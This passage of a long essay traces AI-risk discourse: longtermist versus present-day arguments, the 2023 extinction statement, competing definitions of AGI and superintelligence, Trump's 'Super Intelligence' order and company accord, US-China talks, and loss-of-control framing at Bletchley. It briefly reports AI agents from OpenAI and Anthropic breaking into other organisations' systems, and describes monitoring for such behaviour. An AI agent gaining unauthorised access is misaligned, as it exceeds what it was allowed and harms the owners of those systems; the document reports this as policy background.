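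Structural research can be vulnerable to funding shortages. ACS, Kulveit's group at Charles University in Prague, began experiments in which AI systems of different strength bargain with each other, to find out whether the weaker ones can protect their users. This work needs engineers and a lot of computing power, and the group cut it to almost nothing because it could not find the money.

To address misuse, a company can test whether its own model will help users with weapons and fix what it finds before release, and a government can assign work on misuse to an existing security agency. No company or state can do the same for structural risks, because none can remove the pressure of competition alone. This probably explains more of the difference in funding between the two than the word "structural" does.

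## Future generations or people alive today

People who agree that AI might kill everyone can have different reasons for trying to prevent it. Some think of the roughly eight billion people who would die, while longtermists think mainly of the far larger number who would then never be born. By 2022 the longtermist argument had a prominent place in the introductory material of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Some members doubted that they needed this argument to justify trying to prevent extinction from AI.

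### The longtermist sum

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagined that humanity might one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars and assumed that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On these figures, humanity forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settlement.

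Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although the losses from delay might seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste very little of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the usable time is a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that time, which would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

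The argument doesn't depend on space travel. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed only that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years:

- That comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each.
- One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸.
- Reducing the risk of extinction by that much therefore saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average, or a hundred million.

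The sum counts a life in the distant future as equal to one today, and creating a good life as equal to preserving one. Many people reject the second assumption. The sum is also useful only if somebody can tell that a project lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million rather than raises it. An effective altruist who donated mostly to malaria and deworming charities described the large expected values as "kind of like magic numbers" in an interview for *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025).

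Bostrom thought that if only existing people counted, preventing extinction would be very important but would not outrank everything else. In 2003, extinction would have cut an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a loss he thought was on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease.

### The case without future people

Bostrom's fallback becomes much stronger if extinction is fairly likely and could happen soon. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, argued that most of what effective altruists do about AI and pandemics is justified if AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and biological threats have at least a 0.1 percent chance. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. Nanda worked full-time on AI safety and put the AI figure at 10 to 20 percent, but did not really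 consider himself a longtermist. He wanted introductions to leave out the moral philosophy because every extra claim is another point where a listener may give up.

Two months later, Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, made the point more bluntly, writing that if you are under about 50, AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He relied on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published in the political newsletter Slow Boring, similarly argued that the risk seems worth reducing "even without big philosophy ideas".

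Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley turned this into an argument that a finance ministry could check. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, used the method by which American agencies decide whether a road safety rule is worth its cost. They took estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. They then listed measures that the United States could take, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, and calculated as follows:

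- The measures cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
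- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures therefore pay for themselves even without counting the benefits to future generations or foreigners.

The most doubtful figure is the 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgment. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the evidence as well as ours does, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and on their other assumptions the measures would break even at about 0.06. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, and pandemic defences for nearly all the rest, so their calculation supports a general catastrophe budget better than it supports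 any particular amount of work on AI.

### Where the two reasons disagree

Alexander thought that concern for future generations and concern for people alive today rarely lead to different actions, and he had to invent a case in which they do. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 percent chance of stopping a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice is worth 100 million lives on average, and someone who counts only people alive today has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose the chance to stop the war.

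The two views differ far more on how much to spend. Alexander valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 present lives, which a donor could save for about $30 million through the best global health charities. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the same chance is worth ten billion lives. Alexander dismissed the difference as theoretical because he thought $30 million would reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. That was reasonable when good projects were short of money, but a government that kept spending would eventually run out of cheap projects.

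Shulman and Thornley objected to the results of taking the longtermist argument that far. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to avoid technologies with even a tiny risk, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove such a government. They also thought the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones overlap with them. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of spreading and then a 10 percent chance of permanently destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories halve the first chance, which reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection then halves the second chance, but reduces the total risk by only another 0.25 points.

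People also disagree about catastrophes that leave some survivors. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second ends a history that might go on for another billion years. For someone who counts only people alive today, the second war is about 1 percent worse than the first.

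This affects budgets. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 percent, so a longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move money from nuclear risk to AI. She would also pay for refuges where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, although these would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would build refuges only if citizens were willing to pay for them, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Nanda cares less about the difference between collapse and extinction, and finds it easier to imagine AI killing literally everyone than a disease doing so.

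The most awkward disagreement about AI may be over speed. Bostrom noted in 2003 that those who care only about people alive today have a reason to hurry, since advanced technology might cure ageing within their lifetimes. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, raised the same problem in his reply to Alexander. If campaigners persuade people that AI is enormously important, but not that future generations matter, some will decide that the possible benefits to themselves are worth the risk and try to build it faster. Shulman and Thornley's calculation does not address this problem, because the measures they propose do not require anyone to give up the benefits of AI.

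### What brought in people and money

MacAskill also defended "longtermism" as a name. He preferred to promote a goal rather than a means to it, because people who had joined only to prevent extinction might drift away if AI progress slowed. He cited an early Rethink Priorities test in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with the educated public, while AI came last among about ten risks that people wanted their government to prepare for. But in the organisation's later studies, longtermism did badly and "AI safety" did well. MacAskill himself thought it was easy to guess wrong about such things.

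Nanda's case is better evidence than any of these tests that someone can reject much of the longtermist premise and still make AI safety their career. But the movement still influenced him. He wrote that time among effective altruists made the work feel more motivating and gave it high status.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this community works. They treated people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and analysed four of its activities:

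- Online community-building: web forums discuss the ideas, and career advisers direct people to jobs.
- Forecasting: members estimate when powerful AI will arrive, as Cotra did.
- Research papers: members write about AI safety and circulate the papers on their own forums.
- Prize competitions: organisers pay outsiders and newcomers to work on the community's questions. One competition in April 2022 offered $20,000 for arguments about AI safety.

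The study begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a company. Each step leads to the next, and none obviously requires a formal argument about 10¹⁶ lives. The study describes a single community and does not examine the parallel AI ethics community in depth, so it can't show whether these methods recruit people unusually well.

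The same closeness kept others out. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to the feeling that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". That suspicion has since weakened. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Most of the increase came after ChatGPT's release and the bankruptcy of longtermism's best-known donor, and better AI is a likelier cause than the bankruptcy.

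The longtermist argument probably mattered more to donors, because effective altruists rank causes against each other. A donor who counts only present lives can reasonably choose bed nets over AI research, as Taillandier and colleagues' interviewee did, but that choice is hard to justify for a donor who counts 10¹⁶ future lives. Taillandier and colleagues report that many effective altruist organisations moved their focus from global poverty to AI risk, though improvements in AI at the time may also have contributed to the shift.

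The available totals for giving count very different things:

| Who gave | When | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Over $170 million | AI risk and biosecurity, but also criminal justice reform and animal welfare |
| Donors through GiveWell | 2018 | Over $140 million | Charities that GiveWell considered highly effective, through grants and its influence on individual donors |
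| All funders worldwide | 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord's estimate of spending to reduce existential risk from AI |
| Coefficient Giving | January 2024 to late 2025 | Over $205 million | Non-profits, universities and researchers "navigating transformative AI" |

The first two rows come from Taillandier and colleagues, the third from Shulman and Thornley, and the last from Transformer. By these figures, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave roughly $100 million a year under its AI heading, at least twice Ord's estimate for the whole world in 2020. None of the totals separates what donors gave for the sake of future generations from what they gave for the sake of their own children.

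The table does not include the FTX Future Fund, a large longtermist fund that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed in 2022. The fund promised to support projects that would improve "humanity's long-term prospects", but it closed the same year, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2015 open letter, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

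Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement named extinction, but it did not mention future generations, so a reader could agree without having a view on people who do not exist yet. It also gave no cause or particular remedy, which made it easier for people building the technology to sign. Laboratory leaders supported the statement two months after a letter had asked laboratories to pause.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war fits the present-day reason better than the longtermist one. Governments already prepare for both, and most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors. Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses the same three risks: AI, pandemics and nuclear war. But the word "extinction" keeps the distinction that matters most to longtermists, between catastrophes that leave survivors and those that don't. A single sentence has to leave out most arguments, and ChatGPT had by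 then made the danger seem much closer, so the absence of longtermism doesn't show that the organisers dropped it because FTX had discredited it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics answered that the statement and the publicity around it drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Some added that this suited the companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a *Washington Post* article from the same year whose sources complained of an obsession with one catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". Before ChatGPT was released, an arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had raised a similar worry, saying that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk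 about but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do it and how much that would matter.

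The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The third experiment, in June 2024, repeated questions from the first two.

| Rating | First result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
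| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The labels "borderline" and "not significant" account for the 69 hypotheses tested. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics, and it did not recur. Judging by the published p-value, the repeat makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. But the design had changed slightly. Participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, and people may answer more evenly when they can compare statements.

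In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps they did not take that scenario seriously, or a scale that stops at ten could not capture the difference. Either way, few of them seem to have weighed the risk by the number of future lives at stake, as Bostrom does.

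Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people indifferent to bias or job losses. But a survey participant can be concerned about many risks at once, whereas a foundation has limited money and a parliamentary committee has limited time, so whatever they spend on extinction is unavailable for problems such as deepfakes. Newspapers may also print a story about extinction in place of one about bias. The experiment did not test the effect of that substitution, because it compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing.

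There is less evidence about institutions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, later said publicly that he had been wrong. He thought the campaigns for AI safety and AI ethics had often helped each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they were generally unwilling to work together. His opinion carries some weight because he reversed his own position. The clearest known shift in funding, which Taillandier and colleagues describe, took attention from global poverty rather than from work on biased algorithms.

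### How far the field has left effective altruism

After FTX collapsed, some people who shared effective altruism's ideas began to call themselves "EA-adjacent". In April 2025, during an argument about this habit, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he was still an effective altruist. He took FTX as a warning against doing evil for clever altruistic reasons, but saw no need to give up the philosophy. He felt he had to say so, which suggests the label had become a liability even for someone who had never needed longtermism to explain his work.

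The funding has changed much less. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, donors to AI safety still very often have strong ties to effective altruism, and a small circle of them pays for much of the training of new researchers. METR, a non-profit that tests the laboratories' models, has hired from the laboratories, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It is hard to judge the laboratories' distance from the movement by what their staff call themselves, because employees can stop calling themselves effective altruists without changing their views, their friends or who pays them.

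## AGI, transformative AI, powerful AI and superintelligence

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction are usually worried about only some kinds of AI, so they have needed a name for those kinds. "AGI", "transformative AI", "powerful AI" and "superintelligence" have all been common since 2014. The choice of name affects which systems count and how soon they seem likely to arrive.

The oldest of these terms is "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to Goertzel, the early supporter of Yudkowsky's institute, who popularised it in the 2000s. They wanted to distinguish machines that could learn almost any task from programs that did one thing, such as play chess. They didn't specify how general a machine had to be, and people have since set the threshold differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter has one of the best-known definitions: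 "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In his 2014 book, Bostrom set a higher threshold, defining a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He did so because he thought power tends to go to whoever is cleverest. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, and he thought people could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. A machine that only matched people would not have that power over them, though he expected it to surpass them soon afterwards.

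Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose the term so that it would still apply to AI that lacked many human abilities. One of his examples was AI that could do most full-time jobs, or work that accounts for more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to hire people.

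Defining transformative AI by its effects suited Open Philanthropy, since a grantmaker cares more about the size of an effect than about the kind of mind that produces it. Its researchers went on to study economic growth and the computing power that such AI might need. The term didn't prompt the funding, since Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority a year earlier, but Coefficient Giving still uses it as the heading for its AI grants.

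Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, used "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found "AGI" imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can control laboratory equipment through a computer, and can be run as millions of copies. The essay is mostly about AI's potential benefits, especially in biology and medicine, which is probably why the definition sets such a high standard in science.

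### One system under four definitions

A hypothetical system could do most office work, including bookkeeping, contracts and routine programming, somewhat better than a typical employee and much more cheaply. But it could not run a laboratory, because it designs poor experiments and interprets unexpected results badly.

| Name | What a system must do | Does the office system count? |
|---|---|---|
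| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Perhaps. It depends on how much of that work is physical |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceed people in virtually every field | No |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Change the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Probably, if employers adopt it widely |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Beat Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and work alone for weeks | No |

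The office system could put hundreds of millions of people out of work without being "powerful" in Amodei's sense. Someone watching only for superintelligence would also ignore it, although it could start the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The table's answer for AGI is doubtful because "most" can be measured in different ways. Office workers earn more than average, so the system might do most of the world's work measured by wages but less than half measured by jobs. The answer for transformative AI is doubtful because effects take time. A developer can test a model's programming before release, but not whether historians will compare it to the steam engine.

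### How the definition moves the date

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The weaker system must pass for a person in a text conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one must pass a harder conversation test, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The office system might meet the first standard but would fail the second, because it can't physically assemble the car.

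The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when experts and people with a good forecasting record ("superforecasters") expect AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Standard | Who forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
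| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Better than top professionals in every desk job | The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
| The same | The institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so the survey implies only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). A newspaper could therefore report that forecasters expect general AI in two years, or in more than twenty, and cite a real forecast for either claim.

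The definitions explain only part of the gap. Metaculus users choose to take part, while the institute recruits its panel, and people who enjoy forecasting AI may predict earlier dates. The institute's standard is easier in one respect, because it requires no robot. It is hard to meet mainly because of the word "every", since a single occupation that AI cannot yet perform is enough to delay the date.

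A survey of AI researchers provides a cleaner test, because it assigned people to questions at random. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some of their 2,778 respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. But the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. The two questions produced forecasts 69 years apart even among experts, although part of the difference may be because the people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon.

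### A definition with money attached

OpenAI agreed to license its technology to Microsoft, its largest investor, but the licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. A low bar for AGI therefore favoured OpenAI over Microsoft. In December 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit for its early investors.

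By this test, the imaginary office system becomes AGI if it sells well enough, while a far more capable system that a charity gave away would not qualify. The test has little to do with intelligence, but accountants can apply it, which they cannot do with the charter's definition.

In October 2025 the companies revised their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. A confirmed claim would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue. The revision reduced the risk that a claim of AGI posed to both companies' businesses, but they published no definition of AGI for the panel to use.

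### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably.

The signatories were a more varied group than those of 2015 or 2023. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Prince Harry. The laboratory heads who had signed the 2023 extinction statement did not sign this one.

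The term "superintelligence" probably made this coalition easier to build. A ban on AGI might have covered products that companies were about to sell, and a ban on "transformative AI" would have sounded like a ban on progress. Hardly anyone's job depended on superintelligence, so conservatives who feared for religion and liberals who feared for democracy could oppose it without giving anything up. Most of the people whose plans depended on it were at the laboratories, whose leaders did not join the coalition.

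Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The institute's preface did define superintelligence, as AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but a developer cannot tell from this definition which training run to stop. If the only sure test is to build the system and see what it can do, the ban comes too late. A workable law would have to prohibit something that happens earlier and is easier to measure.

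In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence outright and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a number a company can calculate in advance.

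Superintelligence was harder to define. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. An office system that handles bookkeeping, contracts and programming arguably covers a broad range, so it might be illegal. The Standard describes the ban as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity, and under that definition the office system would more likely be legal. The wording matters to developers because offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill were sent to committee, and neither has become law.

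### Trump's "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that Americans should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". His reasons for using the word were very different from Bostrom's. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his complaint that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he later called "super" the best and simplest word for a technology he admired.

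A week later Trump issued an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites and reports (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. The new term therefore covers the office system as well as a program that recommends films. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out for readers of a defence magazine that Trump had taken over an existing term of art.

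Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that little would change immediately, because only Congress can alter the definition in a statute and the order imposes no duties on private firms. But a new definition might change which products fall under existing AI laws. The order did not require the White House to publish the proposal.

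The official explanation was that "artificial" understated what the technology could do. Hindustan Times reported a more practical motive, that AI had become unpopular. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. As with longtermism, the name may not be what people dislike. They blamed AI for higher electricity prices and lost jobs, which a new name does not change.

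### The accord with the companies

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page text calls for four layers of checks at each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members receive the reports and make sure faults are fixed. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

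The term "super intelligence" had very little effect on this agreement. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", a term already in use for the most capable systems, and they would mean the same under a different title. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also had a stronger reason to sign than the name, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a promise to audit themselves was much milder than the bill Sanders had just introduced.

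Trump talked mostly about winning. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, according to IANS. Bostrom had also thought that the first superintelligence might decide the future, but he feared that nobody, including the winner, could control it. Without that fear, the same idea becomes an argument for building superintelligence quickly.

The word soon spread within the government. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The standards agency NIST announced that it was changing its wording too. On 8 October, according to Arnold & Porter, Trump posted that the White House regarded anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE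 ENEMY".

### One dialogue with two names

Trump had meanwhile begun using the word in diplomacy. After he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as *The Express Tribune* reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

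Both names referred to the same agenda. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the first meeting would take place by November. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in talks before the summit, and that the governments had not yet said which incidents would qualify or what information they would share.

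Outside experts expected the channel to deal with existing systems, so the definition it needs most is that of "incident". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

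On 10 November Bessent told an American audience that the government had begun a dialogue with China "on SI". The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging these methods would be useful whatever term the government used for the technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted to keep "AI" under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account also promised more cooperation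 on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

This is the one place where the choice of meaning could matter a great deal. The promise covers any software that recommends a target if "SI" is defined as in Trump's order, but it may cover nothing that either army owns if the term has Bostrom's meaning. Bessent then spoke only of "major" military operations, which is narrower than "any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the agreement in a written statement, so there is no text to settle the question.

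### What each side got from the word

Trump could present it as a diplomatic success that China's leader had accepted his name for the technology. For Beijing, a kind remark about the name was an easy courtesy to a president it wanted to keep friendly while his officials tightened the rules on chip exports. Neither government seems to have changed its policy because of the word. The break-ins by AI agents are a better explanation for the incident channel, and they happened before Trump began to promote "super intelligence".

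The new name met ridicule at home. In late November Trump claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make it mandatory, but Trump did not say for whom. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* collects the replies, including one from Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, who said he would disregard anyone who backed the phrase. Because the name marks its users as Trump supporters, it is unlikely to win over people who already distrust both Trump and AI.

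Campaigners for a ban probably lost the most. A year earlier "superintelligence" had meant a machine that did not exist yet, which was why Bannon and Rice could both oppose it. VOA, which the American government funds, now uses "SI" for ordinary AI, and both meanings appear in a single article. In it, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Trump says the United States is proud to lead the world in superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, wants to ban "artificial superintelligence". Her term differs from Trump's only by the word "artificial", so a reader who has just learned that SI means AI could easily think she wants to ban all AI.

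## Loss of control as the name used with governments

Laws and diplomatic texts about dangerous AI often refer to "loss of control" without specifying how intelligent a machine has to be. The term describes a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Researchers worry about much the same disasters, but they more often talk about misalignment.

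Misalignment is a fault in a system's goals, and only people who can examine the model have much chance of finding it. A ministry can prepare for loss of control without settling what those goals are, because loss of control is an event, like a burst dam. The ministry can decide which official receives the warning, who may order a data centre to shut down and how hospitals will operate during the shutdown.

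A plan for loss of control also covers causes other than misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argue that an ordinary malfunction could lead to loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment. They advise officials to start with a model's surroundings, such as the tools it can access, because they think researchers understand too little about models' abilities and tendencies.

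People worried about losing control of AI before they commonly called it "loss of control". Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four recent definitions of the term, but most of the works never used it. Regulators already knew the term from other industries. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in nuclear regulation that somebody has lost a radioactive source. This familiarity probably made loss of control of AI sound like a normal subject for a government agency, although Stix and colleagues found the older meanings too varied to provide a definition.

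### The wording at Bletchley

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The programme included a round table on loss of control, but the joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns more vaguely of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

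That sentence contains both the officials' and the researchers' words, but only the officials' word lasted. Later in the declaration, governments ask developers to prevent "misuse and issues of control", with no mention of alignment. In a summary of the agreement on her website the next day, the British MP Julia Lopez wrote of "unintended issues of control of frontier AI". Her readers would learn that someone might lose control of AI, but not that the AI's goals could be the reason.

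People who feared extinction noticed that the declaration did not mention an AI takeover. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion among effective altruists, one reader pointed out the omission but still found the wording slightly better than expected, grading it "maybe B+". The reader also thought the number and importance of the countries very good. The list included both China and the United States, as well as Israel, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine.

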